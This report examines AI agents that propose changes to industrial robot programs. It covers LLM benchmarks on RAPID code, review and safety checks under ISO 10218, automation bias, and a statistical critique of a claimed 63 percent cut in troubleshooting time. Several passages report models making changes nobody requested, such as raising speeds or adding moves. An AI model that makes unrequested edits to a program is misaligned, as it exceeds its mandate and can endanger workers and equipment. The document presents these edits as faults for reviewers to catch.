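### How well language models edit robot programs

One difficulty with robot languages is that language models learn to program from public code, which contains little robot code. Each robot maker has its own language, and factories rarely publish their programs. Two recent studies measured how much this matters using RAPID, the language of the robot maker ABB. Hyundai's language is probably even rarer in public code.

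Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, studied changes to existing programs, which HD Hyundai's agents also work on. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,720 short movement routines from old projects by AKE Technologies, which builds production systems. Llama 3.1 70B is an open model that a company can run on a single graphics processor without sending its programs elsewhere. Fares and Herbold did not train it further, but gave it AKE's programming rules and a few examples. They asked it to do three things: change a setting such as the speed, add a move offset from an existing position, and reverse a whole routine so that the robot retraces its path.

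The model answered each request ten times, and a program with fixed rules checked the answers. Fares and Herbold counted a request as solved if at least one of the ten answers was correct. By this generous standard the model did well, but it was much less consistent:

| Task, with English instructions | At least one of ten correct | All ten correct | Possible average for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
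| Change a setting | 99.4% | 74.1% | 77–97% |
| Add an offset move | 92.0% | 39.9% | 45–87% |
| Reverse a routine | 83.7% | 52.9% | 56–81% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The routines that fall between them had at least one right and one wrong answer, so their average is between 10 and 90 percent. An engineer who asks once and uses the first answer gets the single-attempt rate, which could be below half for the offset task.

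Many of the errors would be easy to miss. When a position had a long name, the model sometimes changed another setting, often the speed, to match the name. In the offset task, it altered the original move or added unrequested moves. When reversing routines, it made mistakes around the home position, because AKE's rules require an intermediate move when the robot leaves home but not when it returns. With German instructions, the share of routines that the model reversed correctly all ten times fell from 52.9 to 27.7 percent. A Korean company would be wise to run the same comparison in Korean.

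Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and a leading model of late 2026 would almost certainly make fewer of these mistakes. But automatic checking is useful with older and newer models alike. If software can check whether an answer is correct, the system can discard wrong answers and try again, so the engineer sees only answers that passed. This works well for tasks with clear rules, such as changing one speed and nothing else, but no set of rules can confirm that a new path is a good idea.

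AKE's developers doubted that either a language model or conventional software would save them much time on simple rewrites, because they still had to decide what to change, and typing in the new speed takes seconds. They saw more promise in a system that could read the production schedule and work out which robots needed which changes. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, describes a plan to give the model similar examples from past projects for the harder tasks.

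The study closest to the reported combination of AI and simulation comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new RAPID programs from plain-English descriptions. The model could search ABB's manual and 106 working examples from a Nordic vehicle company. It could also use 16 tools to upload a program to ABB's simulator, RobotStudio, run it, and read the error log, joint angles and object positions.

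Without the manual and examples, the model wrote five programs that all looked complete, but only one passed a check of its content. The others contained errors such as plausible-sounding instructions that don't exist in RAPID. With the search, all 21 programs in a further test had the right structure. Correct structure is a weak test, however, and a closer review of ten programs from the full system flagged four for faults including missing tools, unsafe movements and excessive speed.

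In a test with 30 queries, 68 percent of the passages the search returned were relevant, and it found 57 percent of all the relevant passages. A service agent with similar results would miss more than four in ten of the useful past repairs.

The simulator caught errors that could not be seen in the program's text. In one task, a robot with a suction gripper moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The release height was set for boxes 100 millimetres tall. With boxes 200 millimetres tall, the same setting put the tip of the gripper 60 millimetres below the top of the box, and the box did not come free. Every line of the program was valid, but the system detected the failure by checking whether the box was still moving with the gripper after the suction was switched off. Raising the release point by 100 millimetres solved the problem.

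A harder task was to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. The program worked the first time with short boxes. With tall boxes on a different pallet, the first two attempts failed because the arm could not reach some of the positions. The third attempt placed six boxes before a wrist joint exceeded its permitted range. The system then changed how the arm returned to its home position between boxes, and the final version placed all 14. An engineer working at the robot might need a similar series of attempts, and the customer's production line would be stopped in the meantime.

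These few cases come from one simulated work cell, so they can't establish a success rate for factories in general. People had also built the cell in the simulator, defined the tools and signals, and selected the manual and examples beforehand. During the tests, a person started each task, chose when to run a correction and confirmed the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the benefit as less manual debugging, with expert supervision still necessary.

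Their system also did not save corrections for later sessions, such as the right release height it had found for a tall box. Zhou and colleagues suggest storing such corrections permanently and requiring later programs to follow them. HD Hyundai Robotics could do this in an ontology by linking the release height to a type of box and gripper. An agent working on another customer's robot could then look up the height before making the same mistake.

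## Checking a proposed change before the robot runs it

HD Hyundai Robotics has not published how it tests the agents' proposals. The table below lists checks in a reasonable order, from those that need only a computer to those that stop a production line. The sign-offs are examples, since companies divide these duties differently.

| Check | What it should establish | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
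| Compare the old and new programs | Only the intended lines have changed | Reviewing engineer |
| Simulate the new program | The arm can make every move with its load and hits nothing | Reviewing engineer |
| Check signals and safety settings | Other machines still get their signals, and the safety settings are the same | A second engineer and the customer's controls engineer |
| Run at reduced speed | The path clears the real equipment | Field engineer at the robot |
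| Run at production speed | The robot holds its load and meets the cycle time | Customer's production manager |
| Monitor | The fault stays away | Engineer who closes the case |

The old version stays available throughout, so that the engineer can go back to it.

### Checks at a desk

Ordinary software can compare two programs and mark each removed line with a minus and each added line with a plus. For the palletising robot, the agent proposed returning home only after the fifth box. In the simplified program format, the comparison might look like this:

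```
- S3  MOVE L, P5, S=300mm/sec, A=0, T=1   ' set down
+ S3  MOVE L, P5, S=500mm/sec, A=0, T=1   ' set down
      DO3=0                               ' vacuum off
- S4  MOVE P, P0, S=60%, A=0, T=1         ' home
+     IF BOX=5 THEN
+ S4  MOVE P, P0, S=60%, A=0, T=1         ' home, last box only
+     ENDIF
```

The engineer expected the change in the lower half, but the top two lines also raise the set-down speed, which nobody asked for. Llama 3.1 made similar unrequested changes in Fares and Herbold's tests. The comparison has to cover every file in the job, and the old program should come from the robot itself, not from the last backup.

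Next, the simulator tests whether the arm can reach each position and travel between them without hitting anything or turning a joint too far. The simulator needs that robot's own limits. According to Hyundai Robotics' *1.8.1 Main Safety Functions*, the Hi6 controller ships with each joint's range at its maximum, and users can reduce it. A simulator with the factory settings could therefore approve a move that the customer's robot will block.

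The load matters whenever a proposal changes what the robot carries. For example, lifting two boxes instead of one doubles the weight of the boxes and may move the centre of gravity further from the wrist, which puts more strain on the joints. Other robot makers also provide ways to check a change before the robot runs it. *Mode of Robot*, from the Korean company Doosan Robotics, describes how users can verify a task in a virtual mode before running it on the arm.

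The engineer lists every input and output signal in both programs and checks what each one does outside the robot. This check should catch the label printer from the earlier example, which waits for the signal that the robot is at home. Safety settings, such as speed limits and forbidden zones, are usually separate from the robot program. Many safety controllers display a checksum, a short code that changes when any of these settings changes, so the engineer can quickly confirm that they are the same. An agent that works on cycle times doesn't need permission to edit the safety settings.

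### What simulation leaves out

A real robot arm differs from the ideal arm in a simulation because it bends under load and its parts are slightly imperfect. ABB's data sheet for its Absolute Accuracy calibration lists the typical difference between an ideal robot and a real one as 8 to 15 millimetres. Calibration removes most of that error, but wear can bring some of it back. If a worn reducer lets a joint at the base of the arm sit 0.05 degrees off, a tool 2.5 metres away will be about 2 millimetres out of place.

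Positions recorded during teaching already account for these errors because teaching uses the real arm. A new position that an agent calculates from the 3D model is uncorrected, which is a good reason to prefer proposals that reuse recorded positions, as the one for the palletising robot does.

Even a careful model of the surroundings goes out of date when a fixture works loose or a technician reroutes a cable. Workpieces also vary, most of all in shipyards. According to 류, the position of the hull blocks and the width of the weld gaps keep changing there, and the robots also have to cope with wind, rain and dust. A simulation with one perfect workpiece can't show how the program handles workpieces that differ from it.

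A simulated cycle time can be misleading because of the timing of other machines, even when the simulator models the arm's movements accurately. Suppose a robot needs 6.4 seconds per box and boxes arrive every 7.2 seconds on average. With evenly spaced boxes, the simulator gives 7.2 seconds per box. But suppose the gaps alternate between 5.2 and 9.2 seconds, and the conveyor stops whenever a box is waiting. After each short gap, the conveyor stops for 1.2 seconds while the robot finishes the previous box. The average rises to 7.8 seconds, 8 percent more than in the simulation. Running the simulation with a day of real arrival times would reveal the problem before anyone visits the plant.

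### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the complete installation, and both have had new editions since February 2025. The standard is voluntary, but according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, machines that comply with it have been presumed since 7 September 2026 to meet the safety requirements it covers in the EU's Machinery Directive.

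Part 2 (ISO, 2025) defines a "robot application" as a machine that includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the surrounding equipment and the task program, and notes that the risks vary with the program. An engineer who edits the program is therefore changing the machine that someone assessed for safety, even if the hardware stays the same, and should ask whether that assessment still holds.

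For the palletising robot, skipping the return home probably doesn't affect the assessment if the new path stays in the same space and no speeds change. Raising the top speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second instead might affect it. If the arm brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 0.375 seconds to stop instead of 0.25. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 20 centimetres in the extra time. If a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one) protects the entrance, it may now be too close to the arm.

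The central requirement for testing is manual reduced speed. IBF Solutions lists it as a mandatory safety function and gives the limit as "no greater than 250 mm/s". KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* adds that in this mode a safety system must monitor the speed of Class II robots, which include nearly all industrial robots. According to KEBA, one way to meet the reliability requirement for such functions is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 in ten million per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation.

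This protects the engineer from one kind of AI error. If the new program mistakenly sets a speed of 1,500 millimetres per second, the controller should still hold the arm to 250 in this mode. The Hi6 manual gives the same limit and refers to a US standard from 2012, so the figure isn't new.

The standard also allows an optional manual high-speed mode, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. KANBrief's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023) reports that the final drafts of the new edition no longer let engineers watch a robot at high speed with some of its protective devices switched off, and allowed only one active control station at a time, including remote ones. The control station rule matters more once engineers and software can reach a robot over a network, because nobody else should be able to start the arm while a technician stands beside it.

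### Trying the change on the robot

Korean law treats checking a proposed change as teaching the robot. Hyundai Robotics' *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, a reproduction of the legal rules, defines teaching to include changing a robot's sequence, positions or speed and checking the result. This applies whether a person or an AI agent wrote the change.

When someone does this work within the robot's range with the power on, the employer must set guidelines for the operating method, the arm's speed, signals between workers, and what to do when something goes wrong. The workers or someone watching them must be able to stop the robot immediately, and the employer must put a sign on the start switch or take a similar measure to keep others from using it. The employer can't delegate these duties to an AI agent or its supplier.

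Serious accidents with industrial robots are rare. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022) presents German figures for 2011 to 2018, which show 72 to 170 industrial robot accidents a year that kept someone off work for at least three days, and at most two deaths a year. These figures predate AI agents that edit robot programs, so they are little help in estimating the risk from such edits.

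At 250 millimetres per second, a 1.2-metre move takes 4.9 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds at the palletising robot's normal speed. The engineer has time to see a hose tighten or a gripper approach a post, and the arm needs less than a centimetre to stop. But the slow run is a poor test of the load, because a box that would slip in production will probably stay in place. The arm and box carry only a sixteenth of the energy they have at 1.0 metre per second, and the sideways pull on a curved path falls by the same factor.

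The engineer therefore leaves the fenced area and runs the program in automatic mode, preferably raising the speed in stages. Korean inspection rules require the protective devices to be working in this mode and someone outside the protected area to start the robot. This run should include the heaviest and most awkward boxes, with the neighbouring machines switched on. The customer then does an acceptance check. According to 류, besides succeeding in a demonstration, HD Hyundai's shipyard robots have to be productive, durable and easy to use before they can start real work.

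Monitoring continues after the engineer leaves, because rare faults may take thousands of boxes to reappear. It helps to agree beforehand on what would trigger a return to the old program, such as two dropped boxes in one shift. Otherwise, people may keep making small adjustments to a change that has failed. Going back means restoring every file and every conveyor or gripper setting that changed. If someone has moved a fixture since, the old program needs a slow run too.

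### How proposals go wrong

The table gives five plausible failures. They are illustrations, since HD Hyundai Robotics has not described any errors its agents have made.

| What is wrong with the proposal | How it shows | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It includes a change nobody asked for, such as a higher set-down speed. | An unexpected line in the comparison | Line-by-line comparison |
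| It removes a signal that another machine needs. | The label printer stops, or a machine moves too early. | Signal check, or the production run if the printer is missing from the list |
| It relies on an outdated 3D model. | The simulated path is clear, but the real hose catches on a post. | Run at reduced speed |
| It moves the load too fast. | Heavy boxes slip on curves. | Run at production speed with the heaviest boxes |
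| It treats the wrong cause, such as shortening a delay when the sensor is dirty. | The robot improves at first, and then the pauses return. | Monitoring |

The last error is the hardest to find, because the program is valid and passes every earlier test. An engineer could catch it sooner by checking the sensor before accepting the diagnosis, but an agent's confident explanation may make the check seem unnecessary.

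### Whether people notice bad suggestions

Several of these checks depend on an engineer disagreeing with the agent when it is wrong. Experiments in other fields suggest that this is difficult. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent, and the most experienced 46 percent.

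Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of those images wrong. The study was small, with only a few radiologists in the most experienced group. Robot engineers also have an advantage because they can run the program and see what happens, while a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a reading was right. The comparison applies best when an engineer sits at a desk, reads a tidy proposal and decides whether the diagnosis makes sense.

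*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. Most of the losses came in tasks that required a decision, as approving a proposed change does. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that may also lead reviewers to stop looking for them.

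One remedy is to have engineers write down their own diagnosis before they open the agent's, so they can compare the two. This takes up a few minutes of the time the agent was supposed to save, so a company might reserve the step for changes to speed, load or signals.

HD Hyundai Robotics has not published rates of rejected proposals, repeat faults or incidents. A rejection rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a rate of only 2 percent could mean that the agent is excellent or that engineers approve proposals too quickly. The company could find out which by mixing in a few proposals with a known error, such as the changed set-down speed, counting how many the engineers approve, and withdrawing them before the robot runs them.

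## What the 63 percent figure can and cannot show

### What the company timed

The reports of 1 November differ slightly on what fell from 21.5 days to 7.9. Lim calls it "average problem-solving time", while Ko calls it the average time needed to complete tasks. The Korean reports describe it as a period of work. 류 (2026) writes in *21일 걸리던 업무, 8일로…HD현대로보틱스·팔란티어 '피지컬AI' 고도화* that the average period the work takes became shorter after the company brought AI agents into its problem-solving process in August. 홍 describes it in much the same way.

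A fifth report, *HD현대로보틱스, 팔란티어 AI로 로봇 업무기간 63% 단축* (신, 2026), instead attributes the fall to the new way of programming robots. On that reading, the 21.5 days could include ordinary programming jobs where nothing had gone wrong. All five reports probably paraphrase the same sentence in a press release, so comparing their wording can't settle which reading is right.

The 63 percent figure is most naturally read as a cut in resolution time, meaning the calendar days from the opening of a problem to its closing, including any waiting. But the company has not published what counts as opening or closing a problem, and the measured time depends heavily on those definitions. Suppose a customer calls on the 1st and an engineer takes the case on the 5th, approves a change on the 9th, and installs it on the 14th, and the customer accepts it on the 18th. The repair took 17 days if measured from the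 call to the customer's acceptance, but 4 days if measured from the engineer taking the case to approving the change.

A company that switched from the longer measure to the shorter one would report a 76 percent improvement without repairing anything faster. Such a switch can happen by accident when a company moves its service records to new software. Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened here or rules it out.

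They also don't say whether the days are calendar or working days. The percentage is the same either way, but 21.5 working days is about a month.

### What follows from the two averages

The average time to close a problem fell by 13.6 days, from 21.5 to 7.9, a reduction of 63.3 percent. The company now closes problems 2.7 times as fast on average.

The 7.9-day average still includes time spent waiting for a part, for a free hour on the production line or for the customer's acceptance run. If the problems before and after August were alike, any steps the project left unchanged therefore took at most 7.9 days on average, and the steps that have since become shorter took at least 13.6 of the old 21.5 days.

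That is a lot of time for an agent to save by reading programs. No engineer spends 13.6 days watching one robot, so most of the saving, if it is real, must come from less waiting. Fewer site visits could plausibly explain it. If a line is free only on Sundays and a repair used to take three visits, completing it on the first visit would resolve the problem 14 days sooner.

### Why fewer days need not mean fewer hours

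In the Sunday example, the engineer also saves the work of two visits. But resolution time can fall sharply even when the work per problem hardly changes, because it includes the time a problem waits for a busy engineer.

Imagine one engineer who receives 0.95 new problems a day on average and needs one day of work for each. If problems arrive at random and vary in length in the way that textbook queueing models assume, the average time from arrival to closing is

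W = s / (1 − λs)

where *s* is the days of work per problem and *λ* is the number of new problems per day. With one day of work, the result is 20 days, of which 19 are waiting. Now suppose an agent saves the engineer 7 percent of the work, or about half an hour in an eight-hour day. The average falls to 8 days.

The example is invented, and a real service department has many engineers who can help each other, which makes queues less extreme. But it shows that the days needed to resolve a problem can fall by about 60 percent while the hours of work fall by less than 10 percent. Conversely, an agent could cut a day's analysis to an hour without the customer noticing, if the production line is free for repairs only on Sunday.

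A customer with a slow robot cares more about how many days troubleshooting takes than how many hours engineers spend on it. Those hours matter at least as much as the days to HD Hyundai Robotics, which pays its engineers by time, but the company has published no figure for them.

### The expected cut in programming costs

The saving of more than 50 percent in robot programming costs is only a forecast, and no report gives those costs before or after the agents were introduced. The 63 percent cut in troubleshooting time does not confirm that forecast.

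The company hasn't defined programming costs. They could cover only engineers' wages, or also travel, simulation software and the production a customer loses during tests. If wages make up 80 percent of the cost and everything else stays the same, the agents would have to save 62.5 percent of the engineers' hours to halve the total. They would have to save 75 percent if the AI software cost a tenth of the old total. Fewer trips would reduce the hours they need to save.

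Savings of this size may be possible on some jobs. But the reported 63 percent is a reduction in days, which can be a poor measure of hours saved, as the queue example shows.

### How a short follow-up can shorten the average

The company began using the agents at some point in August, 62 to 92 days before the announcement. It must have calculated its average even earlier, in time for the keynote in New York. The slowest cases may not have closed by then, so the average may leave them out.

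The following illustration assumes that the agents had no effect, so problems still take 21.5 days on average to resolve. New problems arrive at a steady rate. Their durations follow an exponential distribution, so an open problem has the same chance of closing on any day, however old it is. Half close within 15 days, but a few take months. The company counts only the problems that opened and closed within the first *T* days.

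A problem that arrives on day 1 has almost the whole period in which to close. One that arrives near the end enters the average only if it closes very quickly. With *m* for the true mean, the expected average of the counted problems is

[mT − 2m² + (mT + 2m²)e^(−T/m)] / [T − m(1 − e^(−T/m))]

The numerator is the total duration of the problems that close in time, and the denominator is the number of those problems. Dividing the denominator by *T* gives the share of all new problems that the company would count. The last column of the table shows the true average that would produce a measured average of 7.9 days.

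| Days of follow-up | Problems closed in time | Their average, if nothing improved | True average that would appear as 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46% | 7.9 days | 21.4 days |
| 42 | 56% | 10.1 days | 12.0 days |
| 60 | 66% | 12.6 days | 9.8 days |
| 90 | 76% | 15.3 days | 8.9 days |

With 30 days of follow-up, a useless agent would produce the reported figure almost exactly. This match is a coincidence, not evidence that the company stopped counting after 30 days. With six weeks, a true fall of 44 percent would look like a fall of 63 percent. With 90 days, the cutoff would account for 6.2 of the 13.6 days, and a reported average of 7.9 days would mean a true average of about 8.9. The improvement would then be 59 percent, which is still very large.

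If the company counts in working days, its position in the table changes, because South Korea had only about 60 working days from August to October.

The distortion also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. If nearly every problem used to take between two and four weeks, hardly any could have closed in 7.9 days without a real improvement. The company may have counted every problem that closed after the agents started, including those that customers reported in June or July. If problems arrived at a steady rate, that method would remove the distortion, but it would also include cases that engineers had already worked on without the agents.

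Counting the open cases corrects the error. In the 30-day example, 46 of 100 new problems close after an average of 7.9 days. The other 54 are still open after an average of 11.6 days. In total, the 100 problems were open for about 990 days. Dividing 990 by the 46 closures gives 21.5 days, the true average.

This division works because the example assumes a constant chance of closing. Real problems may become harder to close as they age, so statisticians normally use the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the chance of closing separately at each age and includes open cases for as long as they were observed. A service manager could use a simpler method: take only the problems that opened at least 14 days before the cut-off and calculate the share that closed within 14 days. If durations are exponential and the average fell from 21.5 to 7.9 days, that share should have risen from about 48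 percent to 83 percent.

### Other explanations for the fall

Even with complete follow-up, comparing troubleshooting times before and after August can't show that the agents caused the difference, because several other things may have changed at the same time.

The most serious possibility is that the agents worked on easier problems. Suppose program adjustments take 6 days and hardware faults, which often involve waiting for a part, take 37. If the old average covered equal numbers of both, it would be 21.5 days. If program adjustments made up 94 percent of the later cases, the average would fall to 7.9 days, even though neither kind of problem had become quicker to solve. Agents that analyse robot programs would probably be given program problems. Ko reports that the companies also wanted projects with quick, measurable results, which are unlikely to be the hardest ones.

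HD Hyundai Robotics may well have compared the same kinds of problem before and after introducing the AI agents, which would be the obvious way to calculate the reduction. A breakdown by type of problem would be enough to confirm this.

Luck is a weaker explanation unless there were very few cases. If the old average is correct and durations follow an exponential distribution, the chance of an average of 7.9 days or less with no real improvement is about 10 percent for three cases, 4 percent for five, and 0.2 percent for twelve. The company made more than 6,000 robots in nine months, so it probably handles far more than twelve problems, but it hasn't said how many of them went through the agents.

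The old average could be the less reliable of the two. If it came from ten problems and one of them took 120 days, the other nine averaged only 10.6 days. A median, the duration that half of the problems stay under, would be much less sensitive to one very long case.

Palantir's forward-deployed engineers may also have helped, since a new project tends to get more of them than an established one. In January, HD Hyundai and Palantir planned to set up their joint training centre "in the next few years", so HD Hyundai's staff probably still relied on Palantir for much of the expertise in August. In the queue example, half an hour of extra help per problem would cut the average from 20 days to 8 without any AI.

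If average troubleshooting time rises again after most of Palantir's engineers leave, the 63 percent figure will have been a poor guide to what another robot maker should expect. HD Hyundai Robotics could reasonably reply that these engineers build software and don't repair robots, and that their support is part of what a customer buys.

The data work that had to come before the agents may also explain the reduction. In the January announcement, HD Hyundai's chairman, Chung Kisun, said that connecting data and workflows across the group would enable faster decisions. An engineer who can see every past repair of a robot on one screen may well diagnose it sooner, even without a language model. HD Hyundai Robotics could argue that the agents and the connected data are one product. The distinction hardly matters to its own customers, but another company deciding whether to pay for agents would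 want to know how much time a good search page would save by itself.

New attention can also speed up work. When managers plan to present a figure at an international event, people may chase late cases and close old ones that had been neglected. Projects like this also tend to start after a bad period, in which case some of the improvement would have come anyway. The steering committee can't explain much of the fall, since the companies were still describing its regular meetings as a plan in November. The company could best answer these doubts with its monthly averages for a year or two before August. If they were flat at around 21 days and then dropped, attention alone would be a less convincing explanation, particularly if the lower level lasts.

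The rising workload mostly counts in the company's favour. AFPBB News reported that production in the first nine months of 2026 was well above the total for 2025. More new robots should mean more requests for help. In the queue example, going from 0.95 to 0.96 new problems a day lengthens the average time from 20 days to 24 or 25. The company could therefore say that it became faster even though its engineers had more to do.

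However, growth could have inflated the figure in two ways. Simple start-up problems may be more common in new robots than in old ones, which would lower the average. Growth could also have overloaded the engineers in the spring and made the 21.5 days unusually long. If the company then hired more people, the average would have fallen even without the agents.

None of these explanations requires bad faith, and several could be partly true. Nobody can correct for them without the service records. Some real improvement still seems more likely than none, because the reported fall is large and fewer repeat visits would be a plausible way to achieve it, but how much of the fall is due to the agents is unknown.

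### The data that would help

HD Hyundai Robotics could answer most of these questions without naming a customer. It would need to publish:

- the events that start and stop the clock, and whether it runs at weekends
- the dates of both periods and the number of problems in each, including those still open at the cut-off
- the median and the share of problems closed within 7, 14 and 30 days
- the same figures for each type of problem, with the rule that decided which ones the agents worked on
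- hours of work per problem, including the hours of Palantir's staff
- the share of problems that came back within, say, 90 days
- the number of open problems at the end of each month

The last item is an unusually good check because it doesn't depend on how anyone calculated the average. In a steady service department, the number of open problems equals the number of new problems per day multiplied by the average number of days a problem stays open. With two new problems a day, an average of 21.5 days means 43 open problems, and 7.9 days means about 16. If the average really fell by 63 percent and new problems kept arriving at the same rate, the number of open problems should have fallen by 63 percent too. If the average fell only because it left out slow cases, that number would be the same as before.

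Repeat faults also matter because they can lower the average troubleshooting time while leaving the customer worse off. For example, an engineer can close a problem quickly by shortening a delay and leaving a dirty sensor in place. When the robot starts pausing again, the company may record two short problems instead of one long one.

### A trial that would settle it

Even complete records can't fully separate the effect of the agents from that of everything else that changed in August, but a randomised trial could. The company would record the type and urgency of each new problem, then randomly decide whether engineers could use an agent on it. Engineers would have the same connected data, access to Palantir's staff and attention from managers in both cases, so the agent would be the only planned difference.

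The company would time each problem from the customer's request to the customer's acceptance. It would follow every problem for at least 60 days, keep the unsolved ones in the analysis, and count each problem in its original group even if the engineer ignored the agent's advice. It would also record hours and repeat faults, and choose the main measure before seeing any results.

If the same engineers handled cases with and without the agent, the time they saved with it would also shorten the wait for the other cases, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. An engineer might also learn a trick from the agent and use it on a later case assigned to be handled without the agent. The company could avoid both effects by assigning whole service teams at random, or by giving the agents to one team after another in a random order. Either design would need more cases, because problems within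 one team tend to resemble each other.

A small trial would be enough if the effect is as big as the company reports. With individual assignment, about 32 closed problems would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 21.5 to 7.9 days. Detecting a 30 percent fall would require about 250 problems. HD Hyundai Robotics might object that withholding a useful tool would make some customers wait longer. It could exempt urgent cases, and as it adds agents for new kinds of problem, some teams will probably have to wait for them anyway.

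## How the result compares with other measurements of AI at work

The 63 percent cut is fairly ordinary among manufacturers' own figures for time saved with AI. It is far larger than the savings in the best-known controlled studies, one of which found that AI slowed people down. HD Hyundai Robotics has not published a controlled trial of its agents.

### Results and targets from manufacturers

In August 2026, the carmaker Hyundai Motor Group held an event in Seoul to present the results of its use of AI. The largest figure it reported was for crash-test research, where engineers now spend about 90 percent less time finding and reviewing relevant earlier cases (Hyundai Motor Group, 2026). Engineers who see an injury risk in a new test want to know whether an earlier car had the same problem and what fixed it. The records used to sit in several systems, and finding them often depended on one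 person's experience. An AI assistant now searches test results, images and engineering analyses together.

Hyundai's 90 percent cut in crash test review time is a result rather than a target, but the company measured it itself and has not said how many engineers or searches it timed. PYMNTS's *Hyundai Cuts Crash Test Review Time by 90% With AI* (2026) cites Tech Times as reporting that nobody has independently audited the group's figures. The 90 percent also covers only the search and the review. Engineers still have to interpret the cases, change the design and run another crash test.

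A second figure from the event is closer to robot service. Technicians at the group's overseas car service centres can enter a fault code or describe a symptom in ordinary words, and a language model analyses manuals and past service records and recommends a diagnosis. The group reports that maintenance response time has fallen by about 42 percent. It does not define response time, which could end when the technician has a diagnosis or when the customer gets the car back. A car technician also has an easier start than a robot engineer, because the customer brings the car to the workshop and no production line has to stop.

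The group gave before-and-after times for only one tool. Staff who answer customers' online reviews now need about 5 minutes per review instead of 35, because AI drafts the reply. The group reported another tool's saving in money. Cameras that read vehicle identification numbers at about 70 production processes save roughly $3.9 million a year, or $56,000 per process, which is useful but small for one of the world's largest carmakers.

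Posco Future M, a Korean maker of battery materials, has so far published only targets. *Posco Future M adopts Palantir AI platforms* (Jung, 2026) reports that the company agreed on 21 October 2026 to adopt Palantir's Foundry and AIP. The company aims to improve customer responsiveness by more than 60 percent, raise manufacturing productivity by 30 percent and halve product development time. Jung's report gives no starting values, so an outsider could not check later whether the company had met these targets.

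Crediting Palantir with all three targets would also be a mistake. The Korea Times (2026) reported the productivity and development targets in July, three months before the agreement, as part of a broader plan for AI in the company's factories and laboratories. Palantir's software will start in sales and marketing, and the company will consider manufacturing later. Even the customer target is ambiguous, because a ten-day reply would take four days if response times fell by 60 percent but a little over six if the company became 60 percent faster.

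McKinsey's *Rewiring maintenance with gen AI* describes a maintenance project in which the size of the improvement depended on what was measured. Machine operators used to deal with breakdowns by trial and error. An AI assistant now guides them through the diagnosis with diagrams from the machine's manual and recommends ways to prevent a repeat. McKinsey reports that unscheduled downtime fell by as much as 90 percent, maintenance labour costs fell by a third, and technicians' capacity rose by 40 percent.

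"As much as" usually means the best case. The labour figures are also much smaller than the downtime figure, since 40 percent more capacity means about 29 percent less time per job. HD Hyundai Robotics has published a figure only for elapsed days, which is closer to downtime than to labour. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so it has a reason to choose a flattering example.

### Controlled studies

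A controlled study compares people with an AI tool to similar people without one over the same period. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes randomised trials in a laboratory, which isolate the cause more cleanly, from trials in workplaces, which give a better idea of what happens in ordinary work.

The best-known workplace study of generative AI, *Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support workers at a Fortune 500 company. An AI tool suggested replies while they chatted with customers. The company introduced it to different workers at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

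The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most, about a third, while the most experienced workers became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers. The tool spread the habits of the best workers to the others, which is roughly what HD Hyundai Robotics hopes to do with its engineers. However, the tool used a model from the GPT-3 era, years older than any a company would have chosen in August 2026.

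Early AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could use it, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

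Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 percent.

A company that surveys its engineers about time savings could make the same mistake. HD Hyundai Robotics would have avoided it if it calculated its averages from the opening and closing dates in its service records, which seems likely because the averages are in days.

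METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents, and has reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The 47 new developers were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both intervals include zero effect, so AI may not have sped up either group.

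METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the participants said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, a saving of 90 percent, which matches Hyundai Motor's crash-test figure. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

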